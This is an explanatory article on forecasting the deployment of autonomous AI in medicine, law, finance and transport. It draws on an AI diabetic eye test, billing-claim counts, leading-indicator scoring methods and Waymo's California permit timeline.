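# Predicting when autonomous AI will be used in medicine, law, finance and infrastructure: signals beyond benchmark scores

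## Why a capable model may not be used in a regulated sector

In medicine, law, finance and infrastructure, a law or a licensing body limits who may do the work and how. An AI system can perform well in such a field for years before many people rely on it. In April 2018 the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. The program recommends either seeing an eye specialist or testing again in twelve months, according to the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018). No doctor reads the photograph first. Yet between 2021 and 2023 only about 0.09% of patients with diabetes in a large set of US health records received an AI eye test of this kind, as Hutton reported in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic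 retinopathy* (2024). The yearly rate barely changed, from 58 to 58.6 per 100,000 patients.

Poor accuracy does not explain this. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues (2018) tested the program on 900 people in primary care clinics. It caught 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not, exceeding the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the investigators had set beforehand. Hutton reports a 185% rise over the same period in remote images read by people, so clinics had not lost interest in remote eye photography either. A forecast of the program's use based on its trial results would have been badly wrong, even though the trial was sound.

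### What counts as use

Capability is what a system can do in tests or demonstrations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Deployment is regular use on real cases with real consequences. It is best measured by the number of cases handled, because products can be installed at many sites and still handle few cases. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker of IDx-DR as reporting that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but those clinics could be using it on very few patients.

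Growth rates can mislead in a similar way. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted insurance claims for a range of AI medical services among some 16 million privately insured US adults. Claims rose about twentyfold, from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. But only 8,272 people, about one in 1,900, received the services over the whole period, and three quarters of the claims were for a single heart-scan analysis.

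Autonomous AI is a system whose output takes effect without a person reviewing each case first, while assistive AI requires that review. Other bodies define autonomy differently, which matters to a forecaster who uses their counts. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to the billing codes US doctors use, divides "autonomous" software into three levels. At Level I, a physician must accept or reject each recommendation, which makes the software assistive under the definition above. At Level II, the software goes ahead unless a physician stops it in time. At Level III, it starts treatment itself while physicians oversee its performance. The distinction affects volume because software that needs a physician's approval for every case can handle only as many cases as physicians have time to review.

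A Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as a "normal technology" distinguishes four processes that lead from a new idea to wide deployment. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Product development, which the essay calls innovation, turns a method into something people can use. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use it. Diffusion is the wider spread of adoption, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change laws.

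Different people control each process, so the speeds differ. For the eye test, the trial ended in 2017 and the authorisation came a year later, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Stanford's health system, one adopter of such software, needed about a year to get it through cybersecurity and IT checks, as KFF Health News' *As AI Eye Exams Prove Their Worth, Lessons for Future Tech Emerge* describes. Diffusion then stood nearly still from 2021 to 2023. Faster invention does not by itself shorten any of the later intervals. (The essay also predicts slow diffusion in high-stakes work generally, a disputed forecast that does not follow from the distinction alone.)

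### Six conditions between a working system and daily use

| Condition | Who decides | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | Regulators, licensing bodies, legislatures | Authorisations, licences, rule changes |
| Someone to bear liability | Legislatures, courts, the parties to a contract | Statutes and judgments; contract terms usually stay private |
| Insurance | Insurers and reinsurers | Policy wordings, including exclusions (clauses that remove a kind of loss from a policy) |
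| A payer or buyer | Public and private health insurers, procurement departments | Billing codes, fee schedules, coverage guidelines, tenders |
| An accepted way to show safety | Regulators, standards bodies, professional societies | Published standards, professional guidelines, trial results |
| Fit with existing work | The organisation that would use the system, and its software suppliers | Very little, mostly suppliers' announcements |

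A model can often do more than the law allows it to do. EyeArt, a competitor of IDx-DR, won its first FDA clearance in 2020 and a wider one, covering three named camera models, in 2023, according to Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (2025). A clinic with a different camera may not benefit from such a clearance, however well the software would read its images. A forecaster therefore has to check what a permit covers as well as whether it exists.

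Liability becomes a separate problem when no professional reviews each case. A reviewer gives an injured patient or client an obvious person to sue. Without one, a cautious clinic or law firm will not go ahead until somebody else agrees to take responsibility for errors. The maker of the eye test accepted liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. Such contracts seldom become public, so someone who watches only courts and legislatures can miss the agreement that decides who is liable. Buyers do seem to consider liability. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) report in *AI Governance through Markets* that AI suppliers have resorted to unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses without a cap, to keep up their sales.

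For insurance, Tomei and colleagues offer a formula that makes the mechanism easier to see. A firm values a project at

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the average return the firm expects, σ(X) the standard deviation of that return, and λ the firm's dislike of uncertainty. Take a hospital that expects to save $1 million a year from a system, with a standard deviation of $0.8 million and a λ of 1.5 (the numbers are invented). The value is 1 − 1.2, or minus $0.2 million, and the hospital declines. A better model that lifts the expected saving to $1.1 million leaves the value below zero. A policy that costs $0.15 million and halves the standard deviation brings it to 0.85 − 0.6, or plus $0.25 million. This is an argument about incentives and no measurement of what hospitals do, and Tomei and colleagues concede that σ(X) may not fully capture fines and legal liability.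 It does show how an insurer could change a decision that a better model would leave alone.

Payment usually requires decisions by several bodies. In US medicine, the American Medical Association issues a billing code, Medicare (the public insurer for older people) sets a fee for it, and each private insurer decides whether to cover it. Many of these decisions appear in dated public documents. For example, a guideline published by the insurer Anthem lists the code for autonomous analysis of retinal images beside the two codes for images that people read. Outside medicine, a procurement department often makes the corresponding decision, which can be seen in tenders only when the buyer is a public body or chooses to publish them.

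Good evidence that a model is safe is not enough if the people who decide on its use don't accept that kind of evidence. The eye test had a preregistered trial. The American Diabetes Association then cited that evidence in its 2020 standards of care, and the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which sets measures for rating US health plans, changed its wording so that an autonomous test would count as an eye exam. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes how one body's approval gave the next something to rely on. A developer's own test is less persuasive, with some reason. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool from Epic, a maker of medical record systems, for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was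 whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. For much legal work, no agreed test exists even in principle, because competent lawyers disagree about what a good filing looks like.

How well a model fits into existing work is the hardest factor to observe from outside. For an AI eye test, staff have to learn to take usable photographs, results have to reach the patient's record, and someone has to book the follow-up. Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR* reports one of the few visible signs of fit, a company's announcement that clinicians can order its AI eye test and receive the result inside Epic's record system. This integration removes an obstacle, but the announcement comes from the seller and doesn't include the number of tests performed.

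### The binding condition

If every condition is necessary, wide deployment cannot start before the last of them falls into place:

T = max(t₀, t₁, …, t₆)

Here t₀ is the date on which the system becomes good enough, and t₁ to t₆ are the dates on which the six conditions hold. The binding condition is the unmet one that currently holds use back. Bringing forward any date other than that condition's, including t₀, does not change T, so a large jump in capability can leave use unchanged.

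By 2021 the eye test had arguably met five of the six conditions. It had FDA authorisation, a maker that accepted liability (which presumably left clinics less to insure), a place in professional standards, and a billing code with a Medicare rate. It still had to fit into an ordinary primary care practice at a cost the practice could bear. KFF Health News reports that cameras cost up to $20,000, and Eyes On Eyecare gives a national fee of $40.28 per test in 2023. At that fee, a practice needs about 500 tests to recover the price of a $20,000 camera, before paying for software or staff. The Californian clinics that KFF Health News visited did about 700 tests in a year, but a practice that does 100 a year would need five years to recover the price.

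Identifying the binding condition here is an inference. Researchers quoted by Eyes On Eyecare name the low fee, the camera and the IT work together, and one could equally say that the payment condition was met only on paper because the fee was too small. Software quality was not the obstacle, since EyeArt has caught 95% of referable disease across 17 studies and its tests fall under the same little-used billing code. The formula also simplifies by treating a sector as one buyer. Stanford got through its IT checks while other health systems had yet to begin, so the binding condition can differ between organisations, and use then rises gradually instead of starting on a single date.

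### Test scores in late 2026

General-purpose models now do well on tests from many professions. OpenAI compared its ChatGPT for Clinicians with physicians on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical tasks. The product scored 59.0, and the physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a newer model, reports 63.4% on the same benchmark, adjusted for answer length. In the same announcement, a research head at Harvey, a legal AI company, compares the model's approach to a discerning lawyer's.

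Scores on longer pieces of work are lower but rising fast. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes a November 2026 model, reports a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, up from 17.9% for the previous version. The score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, rose from 31.4% to 51.4%. Capability may therefore still be what limits use for some long tasks. But it explains little of the difference in use between sectors, because a bank, a hospital and a shoe shop can all buy the same model at the same time and price.

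AI use varies by sector. In early May 2026, 39.7% of information businesses used AI, compared with 33.9% of those in finance and insurance and around 14% of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October, health care had reached 27.6%, against 24.6% for all businesses, according to Census figures charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Heavily regulated finance is well ahead of lightly regulated retail, but the Census Bureau asks only whether a business used AI in any function in the past two weeks. A bank where one analyst uses AI to summarise memos therefore counts the same as a bank whose software grants loans unaided.

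Even the overall share of businesses using AI depends heavily on the measure. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, which is about twice the Census figure for AI use, but neither number measures autonomous use.

### Signals that come before use, and signals that record it

A leading indicator is a signal that regularly changes before the outcome does and improves forecasts of it. Firms' stated plans are a simple example. Early in 2025, about 9% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI by the middle of the year, and the share using it in late June matched those plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). Plans were less accurate in the third quarter of 2023, when businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months and it grew by 14%, according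 to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper summarised by TechInformed. In late 2025, over 20% of businesses expected to use AI, and just over 21% did by the second quarter of 2026. A forecast that carried forward the 17.3% using AI in November 2025 would have been almost four points too low, so the plans improved the forecast on that occasion.

An institutional signal is an observable act by a regulator, court, insurer, payer, buyer or standards body that bears on whether AI is used. Where lack of permission is the main barrier, a permit must be granted before AI can lawfully be used, so a forecaster who sees one granted learns something that benchmarks don't measure. However, the eye test was used very little for years after it was authorised.

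Institutions can also act after firms and professionals have already decided what to do. The American Medical Association's *Criteria for CPT® codes* allow for both early and late action. A permanent (Category I) billing code requires that many physicians across the United States already perform the service, about as often as its intended use would imply. A Category III code, for emerging technology, requires only recent use in humans plus, for example, the support of one specialist adviser or some peer-reviewed evidence of possible benefit. A new Category III code can therefore precede wide use, while a permanent code mostly confirms it, if the association applies its criteria strictly. A signal that follows a decision may still help when the decision is otherwise private. A company that applies for a permit has probably already decided to launch, but a public application would let outsiders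 learn of the plan before the company handles its first case.

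## Choosing what to forecast and testing whether a signal leads it

A forecaster has to choose an outcome before testing whether a signal leads it, because the answer depends on the outcome. For example, a permit can be a good sign that a few clinics will try a product but a poor sign that most patients will ever encounter it. Researchers have measured the use of medical AI in the US in at least four ways, with very different results.

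### Products, hospitals, cases and shares

Products are the easiest thing to count. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026. The yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. A new version of an old product can appear as a new entry, and removing repeats left 1,195 devices. About a quarter of the entries are imaging machines, such as ultrasound and CT scanners, that include AI. A scanner that uses AI to clean up its images counts the same as an eye test that AI reads without a doctor. Alshahrani warns that these figures describe authorisations, not clinical adoption.

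Surveys of organisations suggest that AI use is widespread, but the published figures for hospitals can't settle a question about autonomous AI because they don't show how often a person checks the output. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. The most common application, at 73% of hospitals, was software that turns a recording of a patient's visit into a clinical note. Like the Census Bureau's figures for businesses, the 81% does not separate a trial by two doctors from daily use by all of them.

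Small differences in wording matter too. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, reported that 71% of hospitals in 2024 used predictive AI (software that produces risk scores, for example) built into their records system. Richwine and colleagues reported 57% for 2025. ASTP left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users, which lowers the later figure, so the drop doesn't show that hospitals stopped using the software.

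A mismatch of this kind can change whether a signal appears reliable. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year, a total of about 56%. They expected about half of hospitals to be using it by the end of 2025. The 2025 survey found that 77% used generative AI, and 61% used generative AI integrated with electronic records. Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% figure as far above the projection, which would make hospitals' stated plans a poor guide. But the earlier study's title limits it to AI integrated with electronic records. If 61% is the right comparison, the plans were only about five points too low.

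Adoption looks much lower when measured by counts of cases. Wu, Wu, Theodorou and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion billing claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for codes specific to medical AI. The FDA had by then authorised more than 500 devices. Only two uses, the assessment of coronary artery disease and the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, had passed 10,000 claims, about one in every million searched.

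Growth rates hide this. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that the number of Medicare patients who received AI-enabled care in a year rose by nearly 4,000% between 2018 and 2023. That increase, like the twentyfold rise among privately insured adults, is measured from 2018, when Medicare first covered billing codes for such care and hardly anyone was using them.

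The measures can be compared on a single product, the heart-scan analysis that dominates the private insurance claims. The software, CT fractional flow reserve, assesses narrowing in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. A technician at HeartFlow, its only supplier, runs the analysis and a clinician receives the result, so it is assistive AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare* (Zink, Boone, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2024) tracks its use through all claims to traditional Medicare, the part of the programme that pays doctors and hospitals directly.

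| Measure | Result, 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|
| Products | One |
| Hospitals billing for it | 66 in 2018, 323 in 2022 |
| Share of the hospitals that offer the underlying scan | 17% |
| Claims per year | 1,083 in 2018, 12,363 in 2022 |
| Share of patients who had the scan for diagnosis | 2.2% |

The 17% and the 2.2% are far apart because most of these hospitals used the software rarely. The median hospital billed for it 30 times in five years, and the busiest fifth sent in about two thirds of the claims. (The 2.2% covers the whole period. The share in 2022 alone was probably higher, since 44% of the claims fell in that year.)

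Even a share needs a stated denominator. Hutton's figure for the AI eye test is 0.09% of patients with diabetes, but it becomes 2.2% when the denominator is the cases since 2021 in which a patient had some form of eye imaging. Most of the gap arises because fewer than one patient in twenty had any such imaging on record. The 2.2% is the relevant figure for judging whether software is replacing human readers, while the 0.09% is more useful for planning care for people with diabetes.

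A deployment forecast should give the share of cases handled by autonomous AI as well as the number, so that readers don't mistake a steep rise from almost nothing for wide use.

### What billing claims leave out

Insurance claims are the best public count of cases in US medicine, but they include software only if it has its own billing code. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* lists two large gaps: AI inside medical hardware, and AI that a hospital installs locally or runs through its records system. The hospital surveys capture much of the second kind. Mammography programs share a code with software from the 1990s, so nobody can separate the two from claims alone. Claims also miss pilot projects that bill nobody.

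Counting claims can also overstate the number of patients. Zink and colleagues counted 28,343 claims for the heart-scan analysis but only 15,873 patients, perhaps because a hospital and a physician can both bill for the same scan. They note that a hospital could use the software without billing for it, though the prospect of payment makes that less likely. Each database also covers only some patients. Theirs excludes the private plans that many older Americans choose, and commercial insurance databases contain few people over 65.

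The count of privately insured adults came out in July 2026 but stops at 2023, so it also leaves out the general-purpose models of the past two years. A low number of claims is good evidence against wide use of a product that has its own billing code and is normally billed under it, as the eye test is, but weak evidence about a chatbot that a hospital buys by subscription.

### A question that someone can settle

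The question "Will AI be widely used to diagnose eye disease by 2028?" is too vague to forecast, because two people could look at the same facts in 2028 and disagree about the answer. Specifying six details prevents most such disagreements.

| Detail | What to decide | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| System | A named product or a defined class | Any FDA-authorised software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic disease |
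| Degree of autonomy | Whether a person reviews each case, and when | No clinician reads the photograph before the result takes effect |
| Place | Country, sector and group of patients or clients | Traditional Medicare, United States |
| Threshold | A count, or a share with its denominator | At least 100,000 tests in a year |
| Date | When the use must happen, and when the question closes | Tests done in 2028; question closes at the end of 2030 |
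| Source | Who publishes the number, and what to use if they stop | Medicare's yearly count of services under the code for autonomous retinal analysis |

The full question is whether clinics will bill traditional Medicare for at least 100,000 autonomous retinal tests done in 2028, according to Medicare's yearly counts published by the end of 2030. The gap between the two dates allows for delays in the data. The question needs no separate definition of autonomy because the billing code covers only tests that software reads. If the American Medical Association replaces the code, the question should use the successor code. Other sectors rarely have a ready-made label like this, so forecasters there have to write out what counts as autonomous, including whether a robotaxi with remote helpers does.

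Forecasters should also set the threshold before they look at the signals, because choosing it afterwards would let them make the same signal look useful or useless. For example, the FDA's authorisation of the first AI eye test in 2018 counts as a successful signal if the threshold is 10,000 claims for such tests by mid-2023, but as a false alarm if the threshold is use on 1% of patients with diabetes.

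In law and much of finance, no public body counts the cases that software handles without review. A forecaster may have to use company disclosures or a survey instead. That is acceptable if the forecaster names the substitute in the question and nobody later treats "40% of firms report using AI" as "software decides 40% of cases".

### Where leading indicators come from

The idea of a leading indicator comes from research on business cycles. In December 1937, during a sharp contraction, a US public agency asked the National Bureau of Economic Research which statistics might give the first sign of recovery. In *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, Mitchell and Burns (1938) first dated past recoveries as well as they could, then measured how many months before or after each date 487 series had turned upward. They kept 71 series whose timing had been tolerably consistent. For most of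 these, that meant the series had led, lagged or roughly coincided with at least two thirds of the recoveries it covered.

Their description of an ideal indicator still works as a checklist. It would cover half a century or more, lead by a constant interval, move without erratic jumps, and be connected closely enough with business activity to be trusted in future. They found no series that met the description and thought it unsafe to judge conditions from one series or a few.

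Moore (1961), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals and Recessions*, a reprint of a 1950 paper, then ran a test that forecasters of AI should copy. He checked the 21 indicators that Mitchell and Burns had trusted most against the recession of 1937 and the recovery of 1938, neither of which had been used to select them. As a group the indicators did respectably, with upturns clustered a few months before the 1938 recovery. Individually they were less reliable. Eight of the 21 had gone through an extra contraction between 1933 and 1935, when business overall was expanding. Wholesale prices, which had turned an average of three months before earlier recoveries, turned 14 months after this one.

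Later researchers followed the same practice. Klein and Moore (1982), in *The Leading Indicator Approach to Economic Forecasting*, focused on data not used to select the indicators, from the United States and nine other countries. Diebold (1989) turned the US index of leading indicators into probabilities of a turning point and evaluated them with formal scoring rules.

The method has to be adapted for AI. An economy goes through many cycles, so an economist can test one indicator repeatedly in the same country, but a product usually gets its first permit only once. A forecaster of AI therefore has to pool many products, which works only if they are similar enough for one product's record to be evidence about another.

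### Scoring a signal on twenty invented products

In an invented example, 20 products entered a regulated sector. The forecaster defined "wide use" in advance and gave each product five years to reach it. Eight did. The signal, such as a public insurer's decision to pay for the product, came before wide use for six of those eight. It also appeared for three of the 12 products that did not reach wide use in time.

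| | Wide use within five years | No wide use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal appeared | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| No signal beforehand | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The hit rate is the share of successes that the signal preceded:

H = 6 / 8 = 0.75

The false-alarm rate is the share of failures for which it appeared anyway:

F = 3 / 12 = 0.25

This is easy to confuse with the share of signals that were not followed by the forecast event, which is 3 out of 9, or 33%. Reports that "a third of approvals led nowhere" give that share, which can't be used in the formulas below.

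Lead time is the date of the outcome minus the date of the signal:

L = t(outcome) − t(signal)

An estimate of lead time needs a spread as well as an average. If the six lead times were 4, 10, 14, 20, 26 and 40 months, the median would be 17 months, but only two of the six products would have reached wide use within a year of the signal. All six would have done so within five years, so a signal can be good for a five-year question even if it is nearly useless for a one-year question.

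The likelihood ratio combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. It has one value for when the signal appears and another for when it does not:

LR(signal) = H / F = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

LR(no signal) = (1 − H) / (1 − F) = 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3

To apply the likelihood ratio, the forecaster converts a starting probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplies the odds by the ratio. Eight of the 20 products succeeded, so the starting probability is 40% and the odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. The odds rise to 2 (a probability of 67%) if the signal is present and fall to 0.22 (a probability of 18%) if it is absent.

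For these 20 products, the same answers, 6 out of 9 and 2 out of 11, can be read directly from the table. The likelihood ratio is useful because it can also be applied to a product with a different starting probability. The same signal would raise a product's chance from 10% to 25%, which is still unlikely.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures whether the probabilities improved:

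B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability for a product, o is 1 if the product reached wide use and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of products. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives every product 40% is wrong by 0.6 on eight products and by 0.4 on 12:

B = (8 × 0.36 + 12 × 0.16) / 20 = 0.24

A forecaster who uses the signal gives nine products 67% and 11 products 18%:

B = (6 × 0.11 + 3 × 0.44 + 2 × 0.67 + 9 × 0.03) / 20 = 0.18

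The signal removes about a quarter of the squared error. For comparison, a forecaster who said 50% every time would have a squared error of 0.25.

### Why a good score can mislead

The most common error is to study only successful products. Suppose a payment decision came before six of eight successes and nine of 12 failures. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate would both be 0.75, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the signal would be worthless. Someone who studied only the eight successes might still call it a strong predictor. Failures are harder to find because companies announce launches but seldom announce that nobody used the product. The FDA's list helps a little, since it includes devices whether or not anyone uses them, but it omits products whose makers never applied.

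Products that haven't had enough time to succeed are a related problem. A test with a five-year window ending in 2026 can include only products that received their signal by the end of 2021. Alshahrani dates 977 of the 1,614 authorisations to 2023 or later, so at least three fifths of the list is too recent to include. Counting those devices as failures would make authorisation look like a weaker signal than it is, while counting only the ones that have already succeeded would make it look stronger.

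A second problem is that some firms apply for permits only when they are ready, and by then they may already have funding and waiting customers. That readiness partly explains both the permit and the wide use that follows. The permit is still useful evidence for outsiders, but issuing permits faster would not necessarily increase use by as much as the likelihood ratio suggests. The same caution applies to treating billing codes as a cause of use.

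A forecaster who already knows that the firm is ready can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose signed contracts have raised the probability from 40% to 67%, and then the permit arrives. Multiplying the odds by 3 again gives 86%, but if the permit merely reflects the same contracts, the probability should stay at about 67%. Hospital size can create the same problem in real data. Zink and colleagues found that hospitals billing for the heart-scan analysis had 438 beds on average, against 241 at hospitals that billed only for the underlying scan, and were more often profitable. A hospital's announcement of an AI programme might therefore "predict" use only because big hospitals make more announcements. Comparing large hospitals with each other would test whether the announcement still helps predict use.

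A signal can also look early in hindsight when nobody could have seen it early. Diebold and Rudebusch found in 1991 that the US index of leading indicators performed well on revised data but did not improve forecasts when tested on the data available at the time (recounted in McGuckin and Ozyildirim, 2004). Later real-time tests produced more favorable results for industrial production, though forecasts were still better with revised data.

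The FDA's list has its own delay. When Alshahrani copied it on 15 October 2026, its latest decision was dated 29 June. A forecaster relying on the list alone would lose months of lead time, and a test that used the official decision dates would not show this loss. The test should instead use the date when a forecaster could first have known about the signal. The same applies to signals that people recognise only afterwards, such as a pilot project described as "the turning point" once the product had succeeded.

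With 20 products, luck could plausibly explain the result. A signal unrelated to the outcome would still flag six or more of the eight successes about 4% of the time. If a forecaster tried ten such signals, all independent of one another, the chance that at least one would do this well is about one in three. Mitchell and Burns ran the same risk when they sifted 487 series, so Moore's check on later dates was more useful than rechecking the old ones.

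The likelihood ratio of 3 is also imprecise, with a standard 95% interval from about 1.0 to 8.6. If the signal had missed one more success and appeared for one more failure, the ratio would have been 1.9. The Brier score of 0.18 is too optimistic as well, because the probabilities were tested on the same 20 products used to estimate them. An alternative is to leave out each product in turn, estimate the probabilities from the other 19 and forecast the missing one. The score then falls from 0.27 without the signal to 0.23 with it, an improvement of 0.04 instead of the 0.06 from the first calculation.

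Real products may provide even less evidence than their number suggests. Seven manufacturers hold 72% of the FDA authorisations for imaging machines. If one company's sales force explains the success of five devices, they are closer to one case than five. Alshahrani's statistical models account for this by grouping entries by manufacturer, and a test of a signal should do the same.

A signal can also become less reliable once firms discover that investors or customers are watching it. This is a version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. FDA authorisation looks vulnerable because a company with no buyers could seek a clearance mainly to impress investors. About 96% of the entries on the list came through a route in which the maker must show substantial equivalence to a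 device already on the market. Once the FDA has created a category for a new type of device, later devices can be cleared in the same category. Of the 40 authorisations for new types, 22 led to a total of 181 later clearances in this way.

In the invented example, suppose three more of the 12 failures had obtained the signal in this way. The false-alarm rate would double to 0.5, the likelihood ratio would drop to 1.5, and the signal would raise a 40% probability only to 50%. The hit rate would not change, so anyone watching only successful products would not notice that the signal had become less informative. It is unclear whether this has happened to FDA authorisations, because their number would also rise if more good products were arriving. To tell the difference, a forecaster would have to calculate the false-alarm rate separately for older and newer products, using only those whose five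 years are up.

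## Permits and licences: robotaxis, prescribing and legal practice

Permits appeal to forecasters because they are public and dated. But they are hard to interpret, because regulators issue several kinds and most companies that obtain the early kinds never serve many customers.

### Four kinds of permission

| Kind | What it allows | What a forecaster can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Test permit | Trials, usually with a person ready to take over | The company is interested, but may drop out |
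| Limited pilot | Real cases within a cap on number, place or time | The regulator accepts small-scale use and probably wants data |
| Commercial permit | Paid service under stated conditions | The company can lawfully grow until it meets those conditions |
| Full licence | General practice of a profession, with no end date | A person or firm has accepted continuing responsibility; volume is unknown |

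Robotaxi companies in California need permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a self-driving car may use public roads, and issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry members of the public. It issues four permits, which cover unpaid pilots and paid deployments, each with or without a safety driver.

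"Approved for robotaxis in California" could therefore refer to any of seven permits. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, under all four passenger permits, and Zoox, owned by Amazon, under only the two unpaid pilots. A forecast about paid driverless rides should count only the one permit that allows them.

### Waymo's sequence in California

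Waymo spent years on the early steps. *Tesla vs. Waymo* (EVXL, 2026) reports that the company logged more than 13 million test miles in California and won seven approvals between 2014 and 2023. In February 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let it charge for rides with a safety driver (CPUC, 2022). The later dates come from *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (CPUC, 2026), in which the CPUC approved Waymo's largest expansion.

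| Area for paid driverless rides | DMV approval | Application to CPUC | CPUC approval | Days under CPUC review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, part of San Mateo County | Already held | 12 Dec 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 | 241 |
| Part of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 Jan 2024 | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, San José | 17 Mar 2025 | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
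| 18 counties, including San Diego | 21 Nov 2025 | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 198 |

Waymo began opening driverless rides to the public in San Diego on 2 September 2026, alongside Denver and Tampa, as Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported. If the outcome is the first public rides in San Diego, the lead times are:

- 285 days from the DMV's approval
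- 217 days from the application to the Commission
- 19 days from the Commission's approval

The Commission's approval was the most reliable of these signals but the least useful for planning, because forecasters who waited for it had less than three weeks' notice. Those who followed the application had seven months' notice but didn't know how long the review would take.

Past reviews were a poor guide to the approval date. Reviews of the two earlier expansions had taken 42 and 54 days, and at their average of 48 days, approval would have come on about 17 March 2026. It came 150 days after that date, partly because Commission staff asked on 1 May for more information about children riding alone and rider safety during major disruptions. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had made safety during disruptions a pressing concern. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times,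 and one emergency dispatcher who called the company waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

By late February, CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, a public page that lists every such application, showed that staff had extended the review to as late as 27 June. A forecaster who checked the page each month would have abandoned the March estimate by the end of February. Staff later extended the review to as late as 25 September, as Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026) reported. Both dates were upper limits, and the approval arrived 42 days before the second.

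Waymo's own plan predicted the San Diego launch more accurately than the average of past reviews did. In November 2025 a Waymo spokesperson said that the company would carry its first riders there in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. That forecast was perhaps two months too early.

Opposition turned out to be a weak signal. San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab committee both protested against the expansion, and the staff set the protests aside because they concerned policy that the Commission had already settled. San Francisco had also challenged Waymo's first commercial permit, and lost in court, as Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* describes. Where staff may check only whether an application meets existing rules, a question from the staff deserves more weight than a protest from a city. (The Commission is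 rewriting its rules for autonomous passenger service, so this may change.)

Waymo could open in San Diego 19 days after approval, so by August it was probably almost ready there and held up mainly by the missing permit. The same approval covers Sacramento, but Waymo was still validating its technology there, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). The permit alone was therefore not a good reason to expect rides in all 18 counties soon after 14 August.

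Large-scale use took much longer than first rides. By September 2025, about 25 months after its first permit for paid driverless rides, Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California. A permit's lead time can therefore be three weeks or two years, depending on whether the forecaster is predicting first rides or large-scale use.

### Permitted fleets and real fleets

Some permits set a maximum number of vehicles, but a company may deploy fewer. In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved applications from three companies to carry paying passengers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 driverless vehicles in its first twelve months, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each.

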